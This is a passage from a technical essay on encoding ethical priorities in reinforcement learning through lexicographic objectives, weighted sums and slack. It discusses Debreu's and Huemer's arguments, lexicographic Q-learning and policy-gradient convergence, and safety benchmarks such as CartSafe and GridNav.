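Objective 2 ranks above objective 1, and π belongs to Π₂, the set of policies that are best on objective 2. A policy ρ outside Π₂ does worse than π on objective 2 in at least one state, but it may do as well as π in others, where the denominator is 0.

The formula's denominator can easily be zero. Suppose policy π pays for the shopping, policy ρ steals it, and the robot is already in the street outside the shop. Nothing the robot does from there affects honesty, so both policies have an ethical value of 0. If both earn 5 points on the way home, the formula contains 0/0. The proof only requires π to be best on the ethical objective, so π may also waste time on the way home. If π then earns 3 points and ρ earns 5, the formula contains 2/0, and no finite weight is large enough.

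The formula should therefore use only the combinations of state and policy with a positive ethical shortfall. Where the shortfall is 0, the ethical terms cancel, so the weight has no effect on the comparison. These combinations can safely be left out because the lexicographically best policy already earns at least as much individual value from that state as any policy with the same ethical value. If the proof also takes π to be the lexicographically best policy, it avoids weights that are larger than necessary.

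The 2021 algorithm needs a similar correction because it applies its inequality at every state. In the Public Civility Game, once the rubbish is out of the way and the agent is one step from its goal, all three policies move to the goal and earn the same reward, so no weight can make the Ethical policy strictly better there. The threshold of 0.7 is unaffected because it comes from the values in the initial state.

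Even with a correct weight, the guarantee covers only some states. A policy that is optimal from a given start is also optimal from every state it can reach from there, but it may not be optimal elsewhere. If a customer moves the robot to another aisle, the robot may end up in a state that the policy would never reach by itself. A designer who expects this has to treat that state as a possible start.

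One policy also has to be best from all the starting states together. Some ways of combining objectives make this impossible. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent first receives the rewards (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The score of a value pair (x, y) is

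$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{x^2+1}+\frac{y}{20}$$

Counted from the start, the two options have totals of (3, 20) and (4, 1), which score about 4.16 and 4.17, so the second is better. After the first step, only the remaining rewards count, and these score about 3.24 and 3.21, so the first is better. The agent would plan to take the second option and then prefer the first when the time came. Weighted sums and lexicographic order avoid this reversal, because adding the same earlier reward to both options never changes which is better.

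Even a finite environment may have no optimal policy under some scoring rules. In one example, an agent chooses between the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), possibly at random. If its expected rewards are x and y, its score is 1/|x − y|, or 0 when x and y are equal. The score rises without limit as the probabilities approach one half but drops to 0 at exactly one half, so no policy is optimal.

### Can one reward express a ranking?

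Skalse and colleagues say that there is generally "no straightforward way" to write a single reward for a ranked task that never encourages the agent to put a less important objective first. The embedding theorem does provide a single reward for every finite environment, but the two claims are compatible because they concern different problems.

The theorem gives each environment its own weight. For any weight a designer chooses, a long enough queue makes theft worthwhile, so no single weight works for every shop. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The embedding theorem proves this for finite environments.

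The claims also differ in what it means for a reward to express a task, and Skalse and Abate distinguish two meanings. If the task is to follow a particular deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. If the task is an ordering of all policies from worst to best, a single reward can reproduce it only when the ordering comes from a weighted sum of the original rewards.

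Lexicographic order almost never comes from such a sum. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward reproduces it if at least two of the rewards distinguish between policies and don't order them in the same way or in exactly opposite ways. In the first section, a weight of 3 put an occasional thief ahead of the honest detour. More generally, suppose a robot usually pays but, with probability q, follows the policy of stealing when the queue is long. At an ethical weight w above 2, it scores

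$$4+4q-2qw=4-q(2w-4)$$

The robot outscores the detour, which scores 3, whenever q is below 1/(2w − 4). With a weight w of 1,000, a robot with q = 1/2,000 scores 3.002. Larger weights limit this error to robots that steal less often, but no weight removes it.

Skalse and Abate mostly use the stricter meaning because finding the optimal policy is often impossible in a complex environment. The reward then has to correctly rank the policies that training actually produces. The embedding theorem guarantees only that the right policies rank highest.

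The 2023 paper introduces its result by saying that a linear function can express any lexicographic ordering, but its formal theorem covers only the best policies. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) is more precise in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, where he calls a utility function "quasi-representative" if the policies that maximise it are the same ones the preferences rank best. In a finite environment where an ethical policy exists, a weighted sum is quasi-representative if its ethical weight is above the threshold.

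Rodriguez-Soto credits the economist Gérard Debreu with formally proving the general result from the first section, that no function, whether or not it is a weighted sum, reproduces lexicographic order over a whole square of value pairs.

Suppose such a function u existed for all pairs (x, y) with x and y between 0 and 1, ranked by x first and then by y. For every x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can choose one in the gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). If x′ is larger than x, then (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1), so the gap for x′ lies above the gap for x and contains a different fraction. Every real number between 0 and 1 would therefore need its own fraction. This is impossible, because we can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list but can't do the same with the real numbers between 0 and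 1.

The result doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, because they can be numbered from worst to best. But it does apply to the shop once the robot can choose at random, because the value pairs of its randomised policies fill a four-sided area. The embedding theorem still holds there, because it only requires identifying the best policy.

### Axioms for ranked preferences

Debreu's result doesn't make ranked preferences irrational. Shakerinava and colleagues show that they satisfy most of the assumptions behind ordinary expected utility. They start from the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between lotteries and uses four axioms:

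- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity, from the first section: some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as any q between them.

If preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a utility function can assign one number to each outcome so that the preferred lottery is the one with the higher expected utility. Ranked preferences violate only the continuity axiom. In 1954, Hausner proved that any preferences that satisfy the other three axioms can be represented by utilities that are lists of numbers, compared lexicographically.

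Hausner's theorem concerns single outcomes, while a learning agent experiences a sequence of events. Shakerinava and colleagues therefore add an axiom called Memorylessness, which requires that after any event, either the preferences between possible futures are the same as before or all futures become equally good. In the second case, the event is terminal.

Their main theorem says that preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and Memorylessness if and only if they have a lexicographic utility of the form

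$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

Here e is the first event, τ is the sequence that follows, and r(e) is a list of rewards. The matrix Γ(e) takes the place of the discount factor. It is zero for a terminal event. For any other event, its diagonal entries are positive and all entries above the diagonal are zero, so the total for an objective can depend on the future value of higher objectives but not of lower ones. If an axiom about timing replaces Memorylessness, Γ(e) becomes a single discount factor γ for all objectives, which gives the discounted list of rewards that Rodriguez-Soto's group uses.

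The theorem doesn't say how many objectives there are. To get exactly two, Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. They call this axiom Safety First. The first number in the utility is then the probability of staying safe minus 1, and the second measures success at the task. For an event that is neither unsafe nor terminal, the equation becomes

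$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

Suppose a robot earns 5 points, then faces a 10% chance of the unsafe outcome and a 90% chance of earning another 10. Without discounting, the future has a utility of (−0.1, 9), and the whole sequence has a utility of (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 9) = (−0.1, 13.5). The first 5 points count for only 4.5 because the unsafe outcome cancels everything earned before it.

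Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that in a finite environment where the diagonal entries of Γ are all below 1, one deterministic policy is lexicographically best from every starting state. Ordinary MDPs also have this property, but constrained problems do not, because their best policy may have to randomise and may change with the starting state.

They trace the difference to independence, the condition that mixing two policies with the same third policy doesn't change which of the two is preferred. Constraints violate this condition. If the shop requires an ethical value of at least −1, always paying, with values (4, 0), is better than stealing when the queue is long, with values (8, −2), which breaks the requirement. If each policy is then mixed half and half with always paying, the first still has values (4, 0), but the second has (6, −1), which meets the requirement and earns more,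 so the preference reverses.

The theorem about optimal policies doesn't quite cover the paper's own safety model. It requires diagonal entries below 1, but the model's safety entry is exactly 1 for every non-terminal event because the probability of staying safe isn't discounted. Skalse and colleagues handle undiscounted rewards in their convergence proof by requiring every policy to end the task with probability one. A similar condition would probably extend the theorem to the safety model.

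Memorylessness is also a demanding assumption for ethics. A robot that has stolen an object should go back and pay, but a robot that has bought it should go home, since paying twice would waste its owner's money. Which future is better therefore depends on what happened before, and the memorylessness axiom rules this out. A designer can avoid the conflict by treating "pay for stolen goods" and "pay a second time" as different events, much as the designer of an MDP adds a record of payment to the state.

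## Strict priority under risk, and the use of slack

A policy's ethical value is an average over possible outcomes, so even a small chance of a violation lowers it slightly. Under a strict ranking, a slight difference is enough to decide the choice. Suppose a car can drive to its destination or stay parked. Driving earns 100 points of individual reward but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, with a penalty of 1 point. Staying parked earns no individual reward but carries no risk of a violation, so the strict ranking selects it.

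Driving has an ethical value of −0.000001 and staying parked has an ethical value of 0, so the ranking puts staying parked first. It would do so even if the trip earned a billion points. A weighted sum favours staying parked only if

$$100-w\times 10^{-6}<0,\qquad\text{so } w>100{,}000{,}000$$

This is the ratio of individual advantage to ethical shortfall that appears in the existence proof. With only two options, the embedding theorem applies, and the weight it supplies keeps the car parked.

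In practice, staying parked usually carries some risk too. If driving causes harm 1.0 times in a million and the handbrake fails 1.1 times in a million, the ranking puts driving first, however little the trip earns. The individual objective matters only when the two risks are exactly equal, and risks estimated from data almost never are. To tell these two risks apart, a designer would need records of roughly a billion occasions of driving and as many of parking.

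Small chances of doing good have the same effect. If returning lost property ranks above the task, the shopping robot has to search every aisle for a wallet as long as there is any chance of finding one.

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the attitude with an agent whose direct path to a target crosses an unsafe region. Under the ranking, the agent goes all the way round the region, while under a penalty it can take a shorter path through it. They acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

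### The debate over lexical priority

Moral philosophers have a parallel problem with absolutist theories, which hold that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a theory should apply when you aren't sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is endangering several people. You can save them only by killing him, but you don't know whether he is doing it on purpose.

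Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory on which one consideration outweighs any amount of another. He discusses and rejects three possible answers.

An ethical theory might forbid any act that has any chance of breaking one of its rules. Huemer calls this zero risk tolerance and finds it absurdly demanding. Any act might break a promise you have forgotten, so if breaking promises is absolutely forbidden, every act is wrong. Ranking expected ethical value above individual value is similarly strict about risk, but it doesn't rule out every act. When every option carries some risk, it selects the one with the lowest expected penalty.

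A theory might instead forbid the act only when it is certain to be of the forbidden kind. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply.

The remaining option is to set a threshold for acceptable risk. Suppose you may kill a dangerous skier, if enough lives depend on it, as long as the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. You meet two such skiers on different slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. You may kill either one, whatever you do about the other. But if you kill both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above the threshold, so you may not kill both. Huemer objects that this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not you do the other, then doing both is appropriate. He credits Jackson and Smith, among others, with this kind of argument.

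One reply applies the threshold to whole sequences of acts, so that killing the first skier uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the threshold. A million convictions could still include about 50 innocent people, so the reply would prohibit the whole system. If each juror counts only the risks they have personally created, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A jury whose members have already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty where another needs 95%.

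Another reply applies the threshold to each potential victim separately. A court system is then acceptable because it puts no particular person at much risk, even though it will almost certainly punish some innocent people. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier has three ways to end a just war, and the highest permitted risk to any one person is 10%.

| Tactic | Highest risk to one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
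|---|---|---|
| Shoot one man who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb 500 people who are either all non-combatants or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people | 10% | 1,000,000 |

In this case, the threshold rule forbids only the first tactic, even though it is plainly the least bad. Ranking the three tactics by expected penalty, with 1 point for each innocent death, puts them in the right order.

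Huemer's own solution is to replace lexical priority with a weighted sum, in which a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with a finite weight W, and a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. If W is a million, the car's one-in-a-million chance of a violation counts for 1 point, and the car drives. The ethical embedding can use the same formula, but it requires a weight large enough to reproduce the strict ranking in the given environment.

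Some dispute that risk defeats moral constraints. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that the debate has conflated several types of non-consequentialist theory, and proves possibility and impossibility results about them. Some defenders of these constraints also allow an agent to ignore risks below a minimum (*de minimis* risks).

### What defenders of strict priority can say

The best defence of strict priority starts with its consistency. It violates only the continuity axiom, which an absolutist has a reason to reject because it requires ethical violations to be traded off against lesser goods. Zero tolerance for risk also avoids the trouble that thresholds cause when acts are combined, because if two acts each carry no risk, whether or not the agent does the other, doing both carries no risk.

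Defenders can also limit what the norms cover. Huemer accepts that zero tolerance might be plausible if the norms gave absolute weight only to features that many acts have no chance of having. He considers the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentional harm but sometimes allows harm as a foreseen side effect. A pilot who doesn't know whether a bomb will kill civilians may still know that he doesn't intend it to.

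The norms of Rodriguez-Soto's group also attach each penalty to an action that the agent takes. A shopping robot with a reliable payment record can confirm that it has paid before it leaves, so a strict ban on theft needn't stop it from shopping.

The most useful defence of strict priority is that the designer chooses what ranks below the norms. In Huemer's hardest cases, strict priority sacrifices things of great moral importance, such as criminal justice and help for the poor, but a designer doesn't have to treat these as individual objectives. If the car is an ambulance and its patient has a 10% chance of dying if it stays parked, the designer can include the death in the ethical reward. With a 1-point penalty for the death, staying parked has an ethical value of −0.1 and driving about −0.000001, so the ranking selects driving. Strict priority then overrides only the agent's own task,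 which is much easier to accept.

These replies work best for prohibitions on acts that the agent can recognise and avoid. They work less well for collisions, since any movement might cause one. They also don't help when the agent is unsure what kind of act it is performing. This is Huemer's main objection to using double effect, since you can intend to harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Moving important goods into the ethical reward also brings back the exchange rates that the ranking was meant to avoid, now between moral considerations.

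A designer can also build a threshold into the model without stating it. If the designer rounds a one-in-a-billion chance of collision down to zero, driving counts as ethical in the model. The rounding may be reasonable, but it is a decision about acceptable risk that doesn't appear in the ranking.

### How slack works

Slack makes such a decision explicit. It is the loss on a higher objective that the designer tolerates for the sake of a lower one. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced their version in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* because a strict order can be too rigid. In their example, it doesn't allow a minimal risk in return for a large cost reduction.

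Priority ordering with slack has been tested on route planning for a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. When the driver is tired, reducing fatigue ranks first. When the driver is alert, travel time ranks first, with a slack of 10 seconds. If the quickest route takes 300 seconds, the car may choose a 308-second route with more self-driving stretches, but not a 312-second one.

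Slack is measured from the best attainable value, so some policy always meets the requirement, whereas a fixed minimum, which Tercan and Prabhu call an absolute threshold, may be higher than any policy can reach. In the shop with the faulty till, where the best ethical value is −0.5, a slack of 0.1 permits any policy with an ethical value of at least −0.6.

The method of Wray and colleagues applies slack state by state. It first computes the best values for the top objective and keeps only the actions in each state that are within a small allowance η of the best. It then optimises the second objective using the remaining actions, and so on down the order. To keep the total loss within a slack of δ, they set

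$$\eta=(1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

If the agent loses η at every step, its total discounted loss is η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ) = δ. With a slack δ of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent may lose 0.1 per step.

This worst-case rule can be much too cautious. Suppose the parked car has a slack of 0.00001, ten times the risk of its trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, the allowance per step is 0.0000001, which is less than the trip's risk, so the car stays parked. It gives up 100 points even though the single risky decision would use only a tenth of the slack. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein note in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that policies found with local allowances can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the slack.

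Miura and colleagues instead apply the slack once, to the expected total from the starting state. They solve a series of constrained problems. They first find the best value of the first objective and require every later solution to stay within the slack of that value. They then optimise the second objective under this constraint and continue in the same way.

The best policy may then have to choose at random. In one of their examples, an agent can take an upper path with a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, or a lower path with these costs reversed. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3, which reduces the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7. If the first cost were a penalty for harming someone, the agent would choose to cause that harm in three runs out of ten. A designer can require a deterministic policy, but finding the best one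 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Wray and Zilberstein, in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, extend slack to agents that can't observe the full state. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use it to reduce harmful side effects that the agent's model leaves out. Their primary objective is the assigned task, so slack is the amount of task performance the agent may give up to avoid harm.

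### Why slack needs a fixed reference point

It might seem simpler to compare options in pairs. If two ethical values differ by no more than the slack, choose the option with the higher individual value, and otherwise choose the one with the higher ethical value. With a slack of 1, this rule fails for three options, written as (ethical, individual):

- (9, 5) beats (10, 0), because the ethical values differ by 1 and 5 is more than 0.
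- (8, 10) beats (9, 5) for the same reason.
- (10, 0) beats (8, 10), because the ethical values differ by 2.

Each option loses to another, so none is best. If an agent compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on which pair it compares first. If it starts with (10, 0) and (9, 5), it ends up choosing (8, 10). If it starts with (9, 5) and (8, 10), it ends up choosing (10, 0).

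Measuring slack from the best ethical value removes the cycle. The best ethical value is 10, so the agent considers only options with an ethical value of at least 9. These are (10, 0) and (9, 5), and it chooses (9, 5). It excludes (8, 10) regardless of individual reward.

The repaired rule still doesn't provide a fixed ranking, since the choice depends on which options are available. If (10, 0) is removed, the best remaining ethical value is 9, the limit drops to 8, and the agent switches from (9, 5) to (8, 10). This is ethically worse, even though the agent wouldn't have chosen the removed option. An owner who wants more individual reward could therefore disable the safest option. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the reference value when certifying the system, although the slack would then work like an ordinary minimum.

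The reference point also matters over time, because an agent that gets a fresh slack of 1 at each of ten decisions can lose up to 10 points in total. Wray and colleagues avoid this with their small allowance per step, and Miura and colleagues by measuring the total from the start.

### What a guarantee means with slack

Without slack, every optimal policy is guaranteed to be ethical. With slack, the guarantee is only that the policy's ethical value is within δ of the best attainable. If the best policy commits no violations, each violation loses 1 point, and there is no discounting or praise, then the expected number of violations is at most δ, and therefore so is the chance of at least one violation.

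Discounting weakens this considerably. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 point 50 steps from now counts for about 0.005, so a policy that is certain to commit a violation at that step still meets a slack of 0.01. Penalties of different sizes also share the same slack. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a death and 1 point for a scratched door, a slack of 1 permits either a certain scratch or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death. A designer who doesn't consider these equally bad has to put deaths and scratches in separate objectives, each with its own slack.

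Giving norms and praise separate slacks can make optional the praiseworthy acts that the group's definition makes compulsory. Suppose the norms have no slack and praise has a slack of 0.8, the full score for handing in the lost wallet. The robot is then allowed to ignore the wallet and go home, but it is still forbidden to steal.

A single weighted reward can provide this weaker guarantee without a calculation of the convex hull. Let B be the largest difference in individual value between any two policies. A policy that is optimal at weight w can't gain more than B by giving up ethical value, so

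$$w\times\text{ethical shortfall}\le B,\qquad \text{ethical shortfall}\le\frac{B}{w}$$

Any weight of at least B/δ therefore keeps every optimal policy within the slack, even with infinitely many states or actions, as long as B is finite. For the car, B is 100, so a weight of one million keeps the expected penalty at or below 0.0001. At that weight the car drives, and its expected penalty is 0.000001.

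However, the weighted reward may not select the best policy within the slack. In the original shop, a slack of 1 works like the earlier minimum of −1, and the best policy is again the coin toss between always paying and stealing when the queue is long. This policy ties with both policies it mixes at a weight of 2 and scores lower than one of them at any other weight, so no weight makes it the only optimal policy. A weight above 2 makes the robot always pay, which is within the slack but earns less than the coin toss.

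Slack and weights also respond differently to the size of the gain. The table compares them for a car that is not allowed to choose at random.

| Chance of violation | Gain from driving | Strict ranking | Weight of 1,000,000 | Slack of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | Stay | Drive | Drive |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | Stay | Stay | Drive |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
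| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Stay | Drive | Stay |

With slack, the car accepts a risk within the permitted limit for even a trivial gain, because ethics has no priority over the task below that limit. The car will not exceed the limit, however large the gain, which preserves part of what absolutists want.

### Who chooses the size

How much slack to accept is a moral judgement about risk, so it can't be derived from the environment alone. In the route planner of Wray and colleagues, the driver can reasonably choose 10 seconds of slack, since the time lost is the driver's own. When the slack is a chance of hitting a pedestrian, the car's owner benefits and other people bear the risk. Those people, or a public authority that answers to them, should then choose the amount.

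Whoever sets the slack must also decide what it applies to, such as a trip, a car or a whole fleet. Suppose a million cars each make one trip a day, and the slack is one violation per million trips. If every car uses its full slack, the fleet causes one violation a day on average. To limit the fleet to one a year, the slack would have to be about 2.7 violations per billion trips, and a car facing a one-in-a-million risk on a trip would again stay parked.

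## Algorithms that keep the objectives separate

An agent can also learn a separate value for each objective and apply the ranking whenever it chooses an action. The designer then doesn't have to calculate an ethical weight, and so doesn't need the convex hull or a full model of the environment. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) proposed early algorithms of this kind. They thought such methods would be most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and a further criterion is needed to choose among them.

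### One table per objective

In lexicographic Q-learning, the agent keeps one table of estimates for each objective, numbered from the highest-ranked down. In each state s it starts with the full set of actions, A₁(s), and shortens the list one objective at a time:

$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Big\{a\in A_i(s)\ :\ Q_i(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')-\tau\Big\}$$

The filter treats actions as tied if their estimates differ by less than a small tolerance τ. The agent picks one of the actions left at the end.

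Suppose a shop has two tills, and each breaks down on one trip in twenty. When that happens, the robot leaves with unpaid goods and loses 10 points.

| Action | Ethical value | Individual value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at the slow till | −0.5 | 4 |
| Pay at the quick till | −0.5 | 6 |
| Leave without paying | −10 | 10 |

The ethical filter removes theft and keeps both tills, and the individual objective then selects the quick till.

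The agent corrects its tables much as in ordinary Q-learning, except that each table assumes the agent will later choose only from the actions that survive the higher filters:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in A_i(s')}Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

Without that restriction, the value of entering the shop in the individual table would be 10, as if the robot were going to steal, although the robot will pay and earn 6.

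### Why estimates almost never tie

A ranking uses its lower objectives only to break ties, and learned estimates are rarely exactly equal. Each estimate for a till is in effect an average over random breakdowns. After 1,000 trips with each till, each average is typically off by about 0.07, so the robot might estimate −0.54 for the quick till and −0.47 for the slow one. With a tolerance of 0, it would choose the slow till and ignore the individual objective.

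More training doesn't fully solve this, because a lexicographic ranking can reverse at the limit of a sequence. The pairs (−0.1, 6), (−0.01, 6), (−0.001, 6) and so on all rank below (0, 4), but they approach (0, 6), which ranks above it. An agent's estimates can therefore keep getting closer to the true values while its choice stays wrong. Gábor and colleagues note that their analysis needs special care because it involves both ordinary convergence and a notion of closeness defined by the order.

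Q-learning preserves exact ties between harmless actions if the ethical table starts at 0 and the robot can always avoid every penalty, because the entries for those actions stay at exactly 0. A neural network usually doesn't preserve these ties, because each update also shifts its estimates for other actions.

Gábor and colleagues effectively used a tolerance of 0, according to Skalse and colleagues, whose algorithms require a positive one. A tolerance of 0.3 would usually keep both tills in the example after 1,000 trips. With a tolerance of 0.01, the robot would need roughly 400,000 trips with each till before it could reliably treat them as tied. But with a tolerance above 9.5, the filter would allow theft.

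### When the action-value method converges

Skalse and colleagues prove that their action-value algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the task.
- The learning rates for each state and action add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify.
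- The tolerance is above 0 and below the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions in the same state.

The proof takes the objectives in order of rank. The table for the top objective is learned as in ordinary Q-learning. Once it is accurate enough, the first filter keeps exactly the right actions, so the next table is learned in a smaller environment with only those actions. The result also covers SARSA and Expected SARSA, which update from the agent's current behaviour instead of the best available action. A separate theorem covers Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables per objective.

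Taken literally, the last condition excludes the cases that matter most. If two actions tie exactly, the smallest gap is 0, and no positive tolerance can be below it. The theorem would then cover only environments in which the top objective determines every choice. Skalse and colleagues discuss tied actions in their supplement, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap, and the proof works on that reading.

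They call the condition "quite strong" because a designer usually can't know the smallest gap in advance. The gap can also be tiny. If a penalty arrives 100 steps later, the single-reward method needs a very large weight and the action-value method needs a very small tolerance.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a weaker result for any positive tolerance. In the limit, the agent's loss on each of the top two objectives is at most

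$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 1 point. The result doesn't show that the policy converges, and it doesn't limit the loss on objectives ranked third or lower. Suppose one action has the values (0, 0, 10) and another has (−0.005, 1, −1000). With a tolerance of 0.01, both actions pass the first filter, and the second action is then chosen because it is better on the second objective, despite its value of −1000 on the third. If the designer has ranked three moral values above the task, a small tolerance on the first can lead to a very large loss on the third.

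If the tolerance shrinks towards 0 during training faster than the estimates improve, the filter starts to separate tied actions again. Skalse and colleagues expect a slow enough decrease to work in practice, and they conjecture that a rate tied to the changes in the estimates could be proved to work.

### Multipliers that move at different speeds

The other family of algorithms uses policy gradients. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters θ, often a neural network, and the agent repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that increases its expected reward. Let Kᵢ(θ) be the policy's estimated performance on objective i. Once the agent has done as well as it can on the higher objectives, reaching the levels kⱼ, it solves

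$$\text{maximise } K_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K_j(\theta)\ge k_j-\tau\ \text{ for every } j<i$$

Skalse and colleagues turn the constraints into extra terms with multipliers λⱼ, which can't be negative:

$$L_i(\theta,\lambda)=K_i(\theta)+\sum_{j<i}\lambda_j\big(K_j(\theta)-k_j+\tau\big)$$

The multiplier for objective j rises when performance on that objective drops below the required level, which gives the objective more weight, and falls when performance is above that level.

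Skalse and colleagues train the agent on all the objectives at once, with different learning rates, because finishing each objective before starting the next can be slow. The agent adjusts the policy fastest for the top objective, more slowly for the multiplier that protects it, and more slowly still for the next objective. The ratio of each slower rate to the faster one tends to 0, so each process eventually changes slowly enough that the faster ones have effectively converged.

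At any moment, the agent follows a weighted sum of the objectives and adjusts the weights itself. In the original shop, where the till always works, if the robot starts to steal when queues are long, its multiplier rises until it passes 2, the threshold that the designer had to calculate in the single-reward method.

The multiplier can also have the same problem as a fixed weight when the agent has infinitely many actions. For the robot in the crowded aisle, the multiplier has to grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks to 0.

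### What the policy-gradient theorem covers

By the convergence theorem for this family, if an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm converges to an approximately optimal policy for one reward, its lexicographic version converges to an approximately lexicographically optimal one. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, and the same kind of objective function for every reward. The remaining error depends on how well the chosen functions can represent the policy and its values.

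Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to two common algorithms, A2C and PPO. The lexicographic version of A2C converges to a local optimum, where no nearby policy ranks higher. The conditions for convergence include finitely many states and actions, value estimates that are linear in well-chosen features, and a policy under which the agent can get from any state to any other. A local optimum is a weak ethical guarantee, because the policy of a robot that steals once a week could be one if every small change to it led to more theft.

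The lexicographic version of PPO converges to within some error of a global optimum. The proof assumes two-layer neural networks that can represent the true values, and the error goes to zero only as the networks become infinitely wide.

A weighted sum of objectives can have misleading flat points, where learning could stop too early, even if none of the objectives has any. For example, a curve that always rises and a curve that always falls have no flat points, but their sum can have several peaks of different heights. One step of the general proof rules this out, so that step needs repair. The step does hold for ordinary expected rewards with the same discount factor, because a weighted sum of them is the expected value of one combined reward. An algorithm that can find the best policy for any reward can therefore find it for this one too.

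### The benchmarks

Skalse and colleagues first measured how training time grows with the number of rewards. They generated random environments with four actions and 256 or 512 states, 30 for each trial, and counted the episodes until the agent's average reward stabilized. The time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. The convex-hull method slowed down much more sharply in the Walkroom tests, although those environments also grew.

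This is encouraging, but random environments are probably easier because their rewards rarely produce ties, which leaves an agent with four actions little to decide after the first few objectives. A stable average reward also doesn't show that the agent found the right policy.

They then tested safety in three environments, with ten runs per algorithm. The lexicographic agents had to minimise cost first and maximise reward second. They included LA2C and LPPO, which are lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO, and LDQN, which is lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network. The comparison methods used fixed limits. RCPO limits the average cost, AproPO keeps reward and cost within chosen ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost.

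| Environment | Reward | Cost | RCPO's limit on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Raising a pole on a cart | Leaving the safe region | 10 |
| GridNav | Reaching a goal quickly | Entering unsafe squares | 5 |
| Intersection | 10 for crossing heavy traffic to the destination | 1 per collision | 1 |

In CartSafe, every method except VaR_AC learned fairly safe behaviour. LDQN earned the most reward of the safer methods, about as much as agents trained without any safety objective. But it sometimes left the safe region. The environment allows a high reward without ever leaving that region, so LDQN hadn't found the lexicographically best policy. LA2C and LPPO reduced cost more but earned less reward.

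In GridNav, LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, with about the same safety as RCPO and VaR_AC. LDQN was the safest, but it stayed near the start and earned no reward. Under the ranking, its policy was still the best of those learned, because it had the lowest cost. The environment moves the agent in a random direction one step in ten, so approaching the goal may always carry some risk. A strict ranking would then keep the agent away from the goal, like the parked car in the previous section.

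LDQN's tolerance may also have contributed. Skalse and colleagues set it to 5% of the best estimated value in GridNav and Intersection, and 0.1% in CartSafe. Where an agent can avoid all costs, the best value is 0, so the tolerance is also 0 and leaves no room for error.

In Intersection, every method collided about as often as a random agent but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent improves on the lower objective when the top one is too difficult. But an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions shouldn't be driving, however often it arrives, and the algorithm does not detect when this happens.

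The theorem for action-value methods does not cover these results. LDQN used neural networks and kept exploring at random on 5% of its steps. The Q-learning agents in the scaling test used tables, but their learning rate stayed at 0.01, so the squares of the rates had no finite sum.

### Thresholds break the recursion

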